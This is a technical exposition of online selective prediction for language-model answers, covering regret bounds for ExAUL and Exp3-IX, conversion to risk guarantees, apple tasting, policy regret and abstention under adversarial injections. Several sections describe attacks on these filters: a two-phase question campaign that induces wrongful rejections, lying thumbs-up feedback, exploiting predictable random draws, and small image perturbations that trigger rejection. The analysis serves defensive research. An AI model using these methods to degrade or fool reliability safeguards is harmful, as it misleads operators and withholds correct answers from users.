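The first part is the noise, which is KηT for Exp3-IX. The second comes from starting with equal weights. With η = √(ln K / T), 15,000 rounds and 1,000 thresholds, each part is about 644.

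With the remaining terms included, ExAUL's regret over 15,000 rounds is at most 1,463 with 95% confidence. The corresponding bound for Exp3-IX is about 36,500, which is useless because no learner can lose more than 15,000 in that many rounds. Exp3-IX would need about 9.3 million rounds to match the bound on regret per round that ExAUL has after 15,000.

Lee and colleagues point out that ExAUL's regret bound grows at the same rate as the bound for a learner with full feedback. But the constants differ, and for the same game their full-feedback bound is about 378, roughly a quarter of ExAUL's.

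The saving is a case of a more general result. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) studies learners that see the losses of some options they didn't pick. Its analysis depends on a sum like the one above, in which each option's probability is divided by the probability of seeing its loss. Neu then proved a bound that replaces K with the independence number, the size of the largest group of options in which no option reveals another's loss. For thresholds this number is at most 2, because any two thresholds on the same side reveal each other's losses.

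Neu's version wouldn't cover the 15,000-round game, because it assumes that the same options reveal each other in every round and requires at least 62,500 rounds for 1,000 thresholds. *Improved High-Probability Regret for Adversarial Bandits with Time-Varying Feedback Graphs* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2022) allows this pattern to change between rounds, as it does here with each new score, and its bound also depends on the independence number.

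Lee and colleagues ran Exp3-IX and ExAUL for 30,000 rounds on GPT-5.4's answers to Natural Questions, with a target risk of 0.2. Exp3-IX only reduced the selective risk from 0.282 to 0.246, while ExAUL reached 0.181, close to the 0.166 that a learner with full feedback achieved.

### From regret to risk violation

To turn a limit on regret into a limit on errors, compare the learner with threshold 1, which always rejects.

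Let V be the risk violation, E − αA, where E counts the accepted errors and A the answers given. The learner rejects T − A questions. Its risk charges are 1 for each error and α for each rejection, so they add up to

E + α(T − A) = V + αT

Multiplying the learner's total loss by 1 + λ removes the denominator and gives

(T − A) + λ(V + αT)

The threshold that always rejects pays both charges in every round, so the same calculation gives

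T + λαT

The best fixed threshold loses no more than this one. The learner's regret is therefore at least the difference between the two totals, divided by 1 + λ:

(1 + λ) × regret ≥ (T − A) + λ(V + αT) − T − λαT = λV − A

Rearranging gives the bound:

V ≤ (A + (1 + λ) × regret) / λ

This holds for every sequence of questions and for any learner whose regret is known, whatever feedback it gets. With λ = √T, the term A/λ is at most √T, so if the regret grows like √T, the whole violation grows no faster than √T.

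The choice of λ is a compromise. If λ were 1, the first term alone would allow a violation as large as the number of answers given. If λ were very large, that term would be negligible, but rejections would barely affect the loss except through the risk charge.

### The bound in numbers

Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues puts ExAUL's regret bound into this formula. For 15,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds, a target of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the violation is at most about 0.107 per round, or roughly 1,600 errors beyond the number allowed. To get a bound on selective risk, divide the violation by the number of answers and add the target:

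| Share of questions answered | Violation per round at most | Selective risk at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.107 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.102 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.099 | no limit (the formula gives 1.19) |

The bound on selective risk is uninformative when the learner answers fewer than about 12% of the questions. An operator who wants a guarantee of 0.21 needs about 1.7 million rounds, even if the learner rejects nothing. A coarser grid hardly helps, because the bound depends on the logarithm of K. With 100 thresholds instead of 1,000, the value in the first row falls only from 0.107 to 0.093.

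ExAUL usually does much better than this. In one test, Lee and colleagues split long answers from a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, into 3,528 factual claims, treated each claim as a round, and went through the list five times with a target of 0.3. The claims within an answer depend on each other, which the theorem allows. ExAUL kept 32% of the claims with a selective risk of 0.25, compared with 0.48 for keeping all of them. The theorem's upper bound on this risk was about 0.59.

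The gap between the actual risk and the bound can also be small. Lee and colleagues drew 80% of 60,000 questions from Natural Questions and the rest from the easier TriviaQA, with a target risk of 0.1. GPT-5.4's selective risk was 0.138, which is 0.038 above the target. The theorem's bound is 0.153, or 0.053 above the target, even if the learner rejects nothing.

The theorem also covers only the run as a whole. Across several such mixtures and two models, the selective risk was between 0.16 and 0.21 on the Natural Questions part and between 0.05 and 0.07 on the TriviaQA part. Accurate answers on one topic offset errors on another, so an adversary targeting one topic could cause many errors there while the total stays within the limit.

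### A small violation with every answer wrong

Suppose the adversary asks only questions that the predictor answers wrongly with a score above 0.999. Such scores pass every threshold except 1, so ExAUL initially accepts each answer with probability 0.999. Each error lowers that probability, and after a few hundred rounds it rejects nearly everything.

Over 15,000 rounds, the update rule gives roughly 400 accepted errors. The violation is 400 − 0.2 × 400 = 320, well below the theorem's limit of about 1,480 for such a run, and averages about 0.02 per round. The selective risk is 1 because all 400 answers were wrong.

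A better algorithm couldn't fix this. On these questions, any learner that answers even once has a selective risk of 1.

So the theorem limits how many excess errors the adversary can cause, but it guarantees little about how reliable the accepted answers are when there are few of them. Lee and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions. When low targets drove ExAUL towards rejecting everything, its selective risk was above the target even though the violation stayed under control.

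The choice between the two measures depends on how errors cause harm. If each wrong answer does the same amount of harm, 400 errors in 15,000 questions may be tolerable. But if users base their trust in an answer on the fact that the predictor gave one, they would be misled every time it answers.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation needs a threshold that always rejects. Suppose the highest threshold were 0.99 and the adversary asked only questions that the model answers wrongly with a score of 0.995. Every threshold would accept all of them, so the learner would have zero regret but a violation of 12,000 over 15,000 rounds.

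This premise is easy to break by accident because the rule accepts a score equal to the threshold, so a score of exactly 1 would pass a threshold of 1. Lee and colleagues use a simple fix, capping scores at the largest number below 1 that the computer can represent. Without the cap, an implementation would lose the guarantee on the answers the model is most confident in.

The second premise is that the adversary doesn't see the current draw. The regret bound depends on this premise, because dividing by a side's probability gives the right average only if the adversary fixed the question before the draw. The conversion from regret to violation holds without it.

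Suppose all 1,000 thresholds still have equal weight, and an adversary sees each random draw and then asks a question that scores just below it. The learner always rejects. When the draw is high, rejection had a very small probability, so the learner records a very large loss. On average, it estimates the loss of always rejecting at about 0.94 per round, but the true loss is 0.21. Rejecting then looks almost as bad as making an error, so the learner becomes too willing to accept later questions. An operator whose random numbers are predictable would be exposed to this attack.

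The third premise is truthful feedback. The theorem limits the violation according to the reports the learner receives, and if those are false, the true violation can be larger. Lee and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping some of the feedback over 30,000 rounds on Natural Questions, with a target of 0.2. They then measured ExAUL's selective risk against the original labels:

| Feedback flipped | Rate | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
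|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.181 | 0.199 |
| Right answers reported as wrong | 5% | 0.177 | 0.193 |
| | 10% | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| | 20% | 0.224 | 0.183 |
| Wrong answers reported as right | 5% | 0.182 | 0.204 |
| | 10% | 0.185 | 0.208 |
| | 20% | 0.195 | 0.223 |
| Both | 5% | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| | 10% | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| | 20% | 0.229 | 0.197 |

The largest excess over the target is 0.029. For Llama, as expected, false complaints make the learner more cautious and lower its selective risk, while false praise raises that risk.

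For GPT-5.4, false complaints surprisingly raise the selective risk, probably because of the tied scores. The best group of answers contains 14.8% errors, which is below the break-even rate of about 20.6% for a run of this length. If users also complain about 5% of the right answers, the group appears to have 19% errors, and the learner still does better by accepting it. At 10%, the group appears to have 23% errors, so the learner does better by rejecting everything. Its selective risk then mostly reflects the answers it gave early on, before it had learned to be selective. Flipping both kinds of feedback at 10% also pushes the apparent error rate past break-even and raises the selective risk. The published table gives no rejection rates, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

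All of this noise is random, so it is a weak test of how ExAUL handles an adversary that lies. In many deployments, the person who asks the question also rates the answer. An adversary could give every wrong answer a thumbs-up, and ExAUL would record zero loss and keep accepting. The reported violation would be negative even if every answer was wrong. The theorem therefore applies only if the feedback comes from someone the adversary doesn't control.

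### The same approach for sets of labels

Conformal prediction, a related method, outputs a set of possible labels instead of answering or rejecting. The set contains every label that scores at or above a threshold, so a lower threshold gives a larger set. The learner has to keep the miss rate, the share of rounds in which the set omits the true label, below a target α.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a version where the learner sees the true label only if its prediction set contains it. For example, a user searching for a document can confirm that it is among the results but can't point to it if it isn't there. The paper's guarantee requires examples drawn from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) lets an adaptive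 adversary choose the examples instead and, like ExAUL, derives a limit on errors from a bound on regret.

Threshold 0 is the safe option here because it outputs every label and never misses. The miss rate is averaged over all rounds, whereas selective risk can end up averaged over only a few answers. When the adversary makes the task hard, the label sets get larger instead.

Yang and colleagues relate regret to the miss rate through an inequality that, as stated, doesn't limit the miss rate. It bounds the excess of the miss rate over α by the regret per round plus a remainder, which they expect to shrink and which they examine empirically. But by their definition, part of that remainder equals the excess itself, so the excess cancels from both sides.

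Comparing directly with threshold 0 fixes this. Under their loss, a miss adds (1 − α)(1 − 2α) more than a hit, apart from a small term for the size of the set. The miss rate is therefore at most the sum of the regret per round and a term that vanishes over time, divided by (1 − α)(1 − 2α), which is about 0.6 for a target of 0.15. This guarantee pushes the miss rate towards zero instead of α, which makes the sets larger.

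Their regret bound still contains the factor √K. Their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, used 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds. With these values, the main term of the bound is about 0.60 times the range of the loss per round, so the bound guarantees very little. In practice, the miss rate still approached the target of 0.15, even when they changed the scoring function during the run.

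Yang and colleagues suspect that their bound isn't tight, and the independence number supports their suspicion. For any two thresholds, choosing the lower one always reveals the loss of the higher one. If the lower threshold's set contains the true label, the learner sees that label and can compute every loss. If it doesn't, the higher threshold's smaller set would have missed the label too. The independence number is therefore 1, which suggests that a different estimate of the losses could remove the factor √K here as well.

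## How an adversary causes wrongful rejections

A learner that rejects everything has a risk violation of zero, so the guarantee on accepted errors does not require it to answer any questions. An adversary can exploit this by first asking questions that the predictor answers wrongly with high confidence, which makes the learner cautious. The adversary then asks questions that the predictor would have answered correctly, and the learner rejects them.

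Barreno and colleagues distinguish attacks on a machine learning system's integrity, which get harmful inputs past it, from attacks on its availability, which make it useless to the people who rely on it. Causing wrongful rejections is an attack on availability.

### How much caution one error buys

The adversary's leverage follows from ExAUL's loss. When an answer is wrong, accepting it costs λ/(1 + λ) and rejecting it costs (1 + λα)/(1 + λ), where α is the target risk and λ is the weight on risk. When an answer is right, accepting it costs nothing and rejecting it costs the same as before. Dividing what accepting loses on a wrong answer by what it gains on a right one gives the number of right answers that one error offsets:

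leverage = (λ(1 − α) − 1) / (λα + 1)

For a large λ this is close to (1 − α)/α. The risk violation weighs errors against right answers in the same ratio.

| Target risk | Leverage for very large λ | Leverage in a 15,000-round game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 16.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 54 |

A stricter target therefore helps this adversary. If an operator lowers the target from 0.2 to 0.05 to make answers more reliable, each error counts more than four times as much.

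The adversary's wrong answers have to score at least as high as the right answers it wants the learner to withhold. If they score lower, the learner can settle on a threshold between the two groups that rejects the wrong answers and accepts the right ones.

GPT-5.4's top-scoring answers to Natural Questions have an error rate of 14.8%. In a 15,000-round game with a target of 0.2, the break-even rate is about 20.8%. An adversary can push the error rate past that by adding about 8 questions that GPT-5.4 gets confidently wrong for every 100 top-scoring answers that ordinary users get. Lower-scoring answers are wrong even more often, so the best fixed threshold then rejects everything, and users lose about 85 right answers for every 8 questions the adversary adds.

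### A two-phase attack

Suppose ExAUL has just started a 15,000-round game with 1,000 equally weighted thresholds, and every question the adversary asks has a score of 0.6. The learner accepts the first one with probability 0.6. The adversary asks 200 questions that the predictor answers wrongly, and then only questions that it answers correctly. ExAUL's average update gives roughly these results:

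| | Target 0.2 | Target 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors in the first phase | 53 | 46 |
| Acceptance probability after the first phase | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Right answers needed to bring it back to 0.6 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful rejections during that recovery | 520 | 2,300 |
| Wrongful rejections over the same questions without a first phase | 110 | 420 |

The 200 hostile questions cause about 410 extra wrongful rejections at a target of 0.2 and about 1,900 at a target of 0.05. The recovery is slightly shorter than the leverage implies because ExAUL's constant γ makes it underestimate the loss from accepting when it rarely accepts.

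The adversary can repeat the attack as soon as the learner has recovered. At a target of 0.2, one cycle takes about 920 rounds, so the game has room for 16 cycles. By the end, the learner has withheld about 8,400 of 11,500 right answers, or 73%. Its selective risk is about 0.21, and its risk violation is about 50, far below the theorem's limit. An operator who watched only the risk would conclude that the learner was working well.

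About 22% of the adversary's questions get wrong answers, and all the questions have the same score. A fixed threshold can therefore only reject them all or accept them all and miss the target, so the learner isn't making an obvious mistake by rejecting them.

Lee and colleagues used a language model as an adversary, and it moved towards this strategy. It began with only difficult questions. After the learner had become cautious, the adversary mixed overconfident wrong answers with underconfident right ones.

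### What a rejecting learner can't find out

In the second phase, the learner gets little evidence that the questions have changed. At a target of 0.2, it accepts about 8 of the first 100 questions and gets feedback only on those. That feedback doesn't change its weights, because a right answer has zero loss. The learner recovers only because it is penalized for rejecting. An adversary that runs a copy of the model knows that the other 92 or so questions were wrongly rejected, but the learner can't count these errors.

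Full feedback would reveal these rejections, but the learner wouldn't necessarily recover faster. Because of how the loss is defined, even a learner that adds up the exact losses needs 3.8 right answers to offset each wrong one, or about 3,800 after 1,000 wrong answers. ExAUL recovers sooner from such a long first phase because γ stops its acceptance probability from settling much below 0.003. From there it needs only about 1,400 right answers to get back to 0.6, although it wrongly rejects about 1,200 of them.

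Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced a simple model of this kind of feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In a selective predictor, a good apple corresponds to a question that the model would answer correctly, and tasting corresponds to giving the answer. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter whose users rarely check the messages it classified as spam.

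Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of apple and only one is good. With full feedback, the learner can discard every apple until it is told that it has discarded a good one, so it makes one mistake in total. With apple-tasting feedback, that strategy never discovers the good kind, and the adversary can offer it in every round. The learner therefore has to taste unfamiliar apples at random, with probability q. Over T rounds, it tastes up to about qT rotten apples and discards the good kind about 1/q times before tasting it. The total number of mistakes is smallest at q = 1/√T, where it is 2√T. For 15,000 rounds, that is about 245 mistakes, compared with one under full feedback.

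If instead one kind is rotten and all the others are good, the learner can taste everything until it finds the rotten kind, and it again makes only one mistake. One-sided feedback therefore leads to many mistakes when the learner has a reason to reject by default, and the first phase of the attack gives it that reason.

Helmbold and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Raman and colleagues restate. If a deterministic learner makes at most M₊ wrongful acceptances and M₋ wrongful rejections with full feedback, a randomized learner built from it makes at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes on average over T rounds with apple-tasting feedback. Only the term for wrongful rejections grows with T. In the example with one good kind, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, which gives the same 2√T. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can make fewer than about √T/4 mistakes in that example, or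 31 in 15,000 rounds.

Raman and colleagues also worked out how mistakes under one-sided feedback grow with the number of rounds, T. When some rule in the learner's class labels every example correctly, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the class. With full feedback, the √T case doesn't occur. When no rule fits perfectly, the learner's regret under one-sided feedback is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on a deterministic learner with full feedback when some rule does fit. Regret in these noisy problems also grows like √T with full feedback, so one-sided feedback adds little to the growth rate. ExAUL's regret bound is consistent with this growth rate.

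*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a learner that doesn't taste at random. With n experts to follow, the best of which makes k mistakes, the learner makes on the order of √(T(k + log n)) mistakes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, the learner picks the order of the apples instead of the adversary, but this doesn't always remove the extra mistakes caused by one-sided feedback. For some classes, the number of mistakes still grows roughly like the square root of the number of apples.

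### When rejecting brings information

Gangrade and colleagues studied the opposite feedback, where the learner receives the true label only when it rejects. Their learner has a list of N candidate rules, each of which either answers or rejects each input. They compare the learner with the rule that rejects least often among those that never make a mistake.

The algorithm works by elimination:

1. If all the remaining rules agree on what to do, the learner does that.
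2. If they disagree, it rejects with a small probability p, sees the true label and removes every rule that would have answered wrongly.
3. Otherwise it gives one of the answers that the remaining rules propose.

The learner rejects more often than the best error-free rule only because of the random rejections in step 2, so it makes at most about pT excess rejections. Each time a faulty rule would make a mistake in a round where the rules disagree, the learner catches it with probability p, so the rule survives about 1/p such mistakes. In a million rounds with p = 0.001, the learner makes up to about 1,000 excess rejections, and a faulty rule can cause on the order of 1,000 errors. With p = 0.01, there are up to about 10,000 excess rejections and on the order of 100 errors.

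Gangrade and colleagues prove that, over T rounds against an adaptive adversary, a learner can keep its errors to the order of T^μ and its excess rejections to about T^(1 − μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. No learner can make both grow more slowly, even when the inputs come from a fixed source. The error bound also grows slightly faster than N, the number of rules, so it is weak when there are many rules.

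The two-phase attack wouldn't work the same way here, because a learner that rejects too much keeps seeing labels that reveal its mistake. The adversary would do better to target the answers that nobody checks. If users rate only the answers they receive, the operator could get both kinds of feedback by paying someone to grade a random sample of the withheld answers. Grading would at least measure the wrongful rejections, though it wouldn't change the leverage the adversary gets from the loss.

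### What regret leaves out

The two-phase attack causes little ordinary regret. At a target of 0.2, the learner's total loss over one cycle is about 191. Always rejecting would have lost 190 on the same questions, and always accepting would have lost 198. The learner's regret is therefore about 1, even though it withheld about 520 correct answers.

Lee and colleagues point out that always rejecting is never the best threshold if some other threshold answers questions and meets the target. But they prove a margin of only 1/(1 + λ) per answer given, or about 0.008 in the 15,000-round game. If accepting everything gives exactly 20% errors, the total loss from always rejecting is only about 121 higher than that of accepting everything. ExAUL's regret bound is 1,463, so it alone would allow the learner to reject every question. Even if every answer were right, the bound would allow about 7,100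 wrongful rejections.

An adaptive adversary creates a further problem, because it might have asked a steadier learner different questions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe ordinary regret as relying on a comparison in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly plays something else. They note that a learner could even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into making every option equally bad.

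They propose policy regret instead:

policy regret = the learner's loss − the loss it would have had by using the best fixed option from the start, with the adversary reacting to that option

The two measures are the same for any oblivious adversary, including the fixed script of 200 wrong answers followed by 720 right ones.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an option that the learner has some probability p of choosing in the first round. If the learner chooses it, the adversary sets the loss of every option to 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, the adversary sets them all to 0. Ordinary regret is zero because all options have the same loss within each round. But a learner that had always chosen any other option would have lost nothing, so the expected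 policy regret is about pT.

An adversary can do much the same to a threshold learner using only questions. Suppose the first question has a score of 0.5 and the learner is at least as likely to reject it as to accept it. If the learner accepts, the adversary asks only questions that the predictor answers correctly with a score of 0.9. If it rejects, the adversary asks questions with the same score, but the predictor answers a random half of them wrongly.

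A fixed threshold of 0.3 would accept the first question, get only right answers afterwards and lose nothing. The learner has at least a 50% chance of facing the hostile questions, where it loses at least 0.206 per round on average whatever it does. Its policy regret over 15,000 rounds is therefore at least about 1,550 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the learner is more likely to accept the first question, the adversary punishes acceptance instead, and a fixed threshold of 0.7 avoids the punishment.

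The best fixed threshold for the hostile questions rejects all of them, so a learner with low regret gradually stops answering. In a long game, about half of its rejections are wrongful, and accepting the first question would have avoided them all.

An adaptive adversary doesn't weaken the guarantee on accepted errors. The proof compares the learner only with the threshold that always rejects, and that threshold has the same loss whatever questions the adversary asks. This comparison is therefore an exception to the argument in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. The same reasoning doesn't extend to a claim that the learner rejects only slightly more often than the best threshold, because the adversary could have asked different questions if the learner had used that threshold.

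Arora and colleagues do show that a learner can limit its policy regret against an adversary that reacts only to the learner's last m choices. The learner keeps each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and updates once per batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current choice and responds as if the learner had always made it. If ordinary regret grows like √T, policy regret under this method grows like T^(2/3).

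The method keeps a threshold learner's threshold fixed for a whole batch, so the adversary can find it by binary search. Policy regret doesn't penalize this much, because the adversary could find any fixed threshold the same way. The method doesn't cover the adversary in the example above, because that adversary never forgets the learner's first decision.

### Rejections caused by tampering

An adversary that can alter inputs can cause wrongful rejections without first making the learner cautious. It can change an image that the predictor would have classified correctly until the predictor's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign and then needs a human to take over.

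CCAT is a defense that trains a classifier to have low confidence on altered images so that a threshold will reject them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered test images. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Measuring rejections only on unaltered images would not have revealed this.

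The usual way of scoring such defenses hid the problem, because it treats the rejection of any altered image as a success. Chen and colleagues instead charge for rejecting images with small changes. The next table gives the share of MNIST images on which their attacks caused either an accepted error or a rejection that counts as a failure, when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3:

| Rejections that count as failures | CCAT | CPR |
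|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 16.8% | 3.9% |
| Changes of up to 0.015 as well | 92.6% | 3.9% |
| Changes of up to 0.03 as well | 100% | 4.0% |

The CPR defense searches for a very similar image that the classifier labels differently and rejects the input if it finds one. To cause a rejection, the adversary therefore has to move the image close to a boundary between two labels. Suppose every image is at least 0.225 from the nearest boundary and CPR searches within a distance of 0.075. Then no change smaller than 0.15 can cause a rejection. If the search is also thorough and the classifier labels all the unaltered images correctly, no change of up to 0.3 can cause an accepted error.

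CPR performs worse when rejecting images with larger changes is also penalized. When the penalty fell gradually to zero as the change approached 0.3, CPR's average loss on MNIST was at least 0.130, compared with 0.075 for a robustly trained classifier with an ordinary confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, where many images lie close to a decision boundary, the attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests still succeeded on about 43% of the images against the better of two versions of CPR, even when rejections counted as failures only for unaltered images.

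## How many errors are unavoidable when some questions are hostile

In the two-phase attack, even the easy questions that the learner wrongly rejects come from the adversary, so an operator might not mind those rejections. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model that counts every wrong answer as a loss, but counts a rejection only if the question came from a genuine user.

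The number of losses an adversary can force then depends mainly on whether the learner knows what genuine questions look like. Over a million rounds, with the simplest kind of rule to learn, a learner with that knowledge gives at most 48 wrong answers and rejects about two genuine questions. An adversary can force hundreds of losses on any learner without that knowledge, even if the adversary never sees the learner's decisions.

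### Clean and injected questions

Before the game starts, the adversary picks a fixed source of clean questions and a true rule that answers every question with yes or no. The rule comes from a class that the learner knows. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a question of its own. If it doesn't, the next question is a fresh draw from the clean source, which the adversary can't see before deciding.
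2. The learner answers yes or no, or rejects the question.
3. The learner sees the correct answer, even if it rejected.

The adversary can inject any number of questions, but it can't falsify their labels. The learner never finds out which questions were injected. It has no fixed model or confidence score, so it has to work out its answers from the labels it has seen.

The learner's losses are its accepted errors on all questions plus its rejections of clean questions, called clean rejections. A clean rejection counts even if the learner would have answered wrongly, so it is not quite the same as a wrongful rejection. The learner can't count its own clean rejections, since it doesn't know which questions were clean.

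*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting only gives up a possible speedup. The processor learns the correct branch in both cases. Its designers want to speed up ordinary programs, and they lose nothing if it waits on a hostile one.

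### Rules on a line

Suppose each question is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes if the number is at or above an unknown cutoff. The labels seen so far place the cutoff between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". The learner can answer any question outside this gap with certainty.

A cautious learner rejects every question inside the gap, so it never makes an error, and it rejects few clean questions. Heinzler explains that among the first i clean questions, only the closest one on each side of the cutoff could have fallen in the gap left by the others. The clean questions are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the chance that the latest is one of those two is at most 2/i. Summed over a million clean questions, this gives at most about 28 expected clean rejections. Injected questions can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this bound.

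The same cautious learner fails on a slightly richer class, where the answer is yes inside some interval and no outside it. As long as every label has been "no", a tiny interval could still contain any new question. The learner therefore rejects every new question, including the clean ones.

The standard measure of how rich a class is is its VC dimension, d, the size of the largest group of questions that the class shatters. A class shatters a group of questions if, for every way of assigning yes and no to them, some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. Cutoff rules shatter any single number strictly between 0 and 1. They shatter no pair, because no cutoff gives "yes" to the lower number and "no" to the higher one, so d = 1. Intervals shatter pairs but not triples, because no interval contains the two outer numbers and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2.

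### The weighted potential

If the learner knows the clean source, it can do well on any class with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues' learner summarizes its remaining uncertainty in one number, the weighted potential:

potential = 1 + βs₁ + β²s₂ + … + β^d s_d

Here s_k is the probability that the remaining rules shatter k fresh draws from the clean source, and the operator chooses β. For each question, the learner calculates what the potential would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it rejects the question. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value. After an error, it discards the rules that would have made the same error.

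An error always leaves the learner with the smaller of the two values, which is at most three quarters of the old potential. The potential starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never drops below 1, so the number of errors is at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The learner rarely rejects clean questions, for a different reason. If a group of k questions stays shattered whether the answer to a new question is yes or no, the class shatters the group and the new question together. The learner therefore rejects only when the new question extends unusually many shattered groups. A clean question extends a group of size k with average probability s_(k+1), which has β times as much weight in the potential as s_k. The chance of rejecting a clean question is therefore at most 2/β, and the expected number of clean rejections over T rounds is at most 2T/β.

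With d = 1 and β = T = 1,000,000, the predictor makes at most 48 errors (the bound is 48.02) and at most two clean rejections in expectation. The error bound holds in every run, and both bounds hold against adaptive adversaries. Raising β to 100 million raises the error bound to 64 but lowers the bound on expected clean rejections to 0.02.

On the line, the potential is 1 + βw, where w is the chance that a clean question falls in the gap. Suppose the clean questions are spread evenly, so w is just the width of the gap. An adversary that knows the algorithm can choose the cutoff so that the learner is wrong every time it gets a question in the middle of the gap:

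| Errors so far | Width of the gap | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 500,001 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 978 |
| 19 | 0.0000019 | 2.91 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 1.95 |

After 20 errors, the learner rejects a question in the middle of the gap, because either answer would leave a potential of 1.48, more than three quarters of 1.95. The adversary can cause only two more errors, by asking off-center questions.

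The limit on the line is therefore 22 errors, less than half of what the general formula allows. The formula counts each error as reducing the potential by only a quarter, but an error on the line cuts the gap at least in half. The bound on clean rejections is also loose here. The learner rejects only when w is below one in a million, so the expected number of clean rejections in a million rounds is less than one.

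The higher terms of the potential make intervals learnable. Suppose the clean questions are again spread evenly and the first question is 0.1. No interval has been ruled out yet, so s₂ is 1. If the answer is no, the interval must lie on one side of 0.1. The remaining rules then shatter two fresh draws only if both land on the same side, so s₂ falls to 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If the answer is yes, the interval must contain 0.1. The remaining rules then shatter two draws only if they land on opposite sides, so s₂ falls to 0.18. For a large β, s₂ dominates the potential, so the learner answers "no", where the cautious learner would reject. If "no" is wrong, the potential falls by a factor of more than five. The two values of s₂ sum to 1 wherever the question falls, so one of them is at most one half, and the learner rejects nothing before its first error.

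Goel and colleagues' earlier learner tracked one value of k at a time, with a new error budget for each. Its bounds were about d² ln T errors and 6d clean rejections, but Goel and colleagues conjectured that the errors should grow only in proportion to d. A proof using the weighted potential confirms this. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it lowers the error bound from about 1,400 to 480 and the clean-rejection bound from 60 to two.

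The new learner updates only after errors, so it also works with partial feedback. But computing the potential generally takes time exponential in d, so these results are about how much can be learned in principle.

### The price of not knowing the source

A learner usually doesn't know the clean source, and it can't safely estimate it from past questions because the adversary may have injected many of them. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that when the learner doesn't know the source, an adversary can force losses that grow like √T, even for a class with d = 1.

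The line doesn't show the effect of not knowing the source, since the cautious learner above doesn't need to know it. Edelman and Goel instead use a tree in which each node is a question. Each possible rule answers "yes" for the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf and "no" for all others. No pair of nodes is shattered. If two nodes lie on a common path, "yes" for the lower one forces "yes" for the upper one, and otherwise they can't both be "yes".

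Here is a version of their attack with a million rounds, where every node has 1,000 children:

1. The adversary picks a path at random and divides the game into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds.
2. In the first block, each question is a random child of the root. In the second, it is a random child of the next node on the path, and so on. Exactly one of the 1,000 children in each block has the answer "yes".
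3. The adversary picks one block at random and makes its distribution the clean source. It injects the questions in all the other blocks.

The blocks all look alike, so the clean one can't be distinguished from the rest. Suppose the learner is asked about a child it hasn't seen before, and the "yes" child of that block hasn't appeared yet. If it answers, it is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000, as long as another unseen child remains. If it rejects, the rejection is clean with probability exactly 1/1,000. Either way, the question adds at least 1/1,000 to the expected total of wrong answers and clean rejections.

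About 432 of the 1,000 questions in each block are of this kind, because the others are repeats or come after the "yes" child. Over 1,000 blocks, every learner therefore has at least about 430 expected losses. A learner that knew the clean source could reject everything in the other 999 blocks without penalty and answer "no" in the clean block until it saw the "yes" child, so it would make at most one error in the whole game.

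The adversary in this attack is oblivious, meaning it doesn't adapt to the learner's decisions, and it doesn't need to know the algorithm. Hiding those decisions from users would therefore not prevent these errors.

An operator can trade errors for rejections of clean questions, or the reverse, but only at a fixed rate. Suppose the adversary instead uses 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, with 10,000 children per node. Always answering "no" to uncertain questions now causes only about 63 errors. Rejecting every uncertain question means rejecting about 4,300 clean ones, because each rejected question has a 1/100 chance of being clean.

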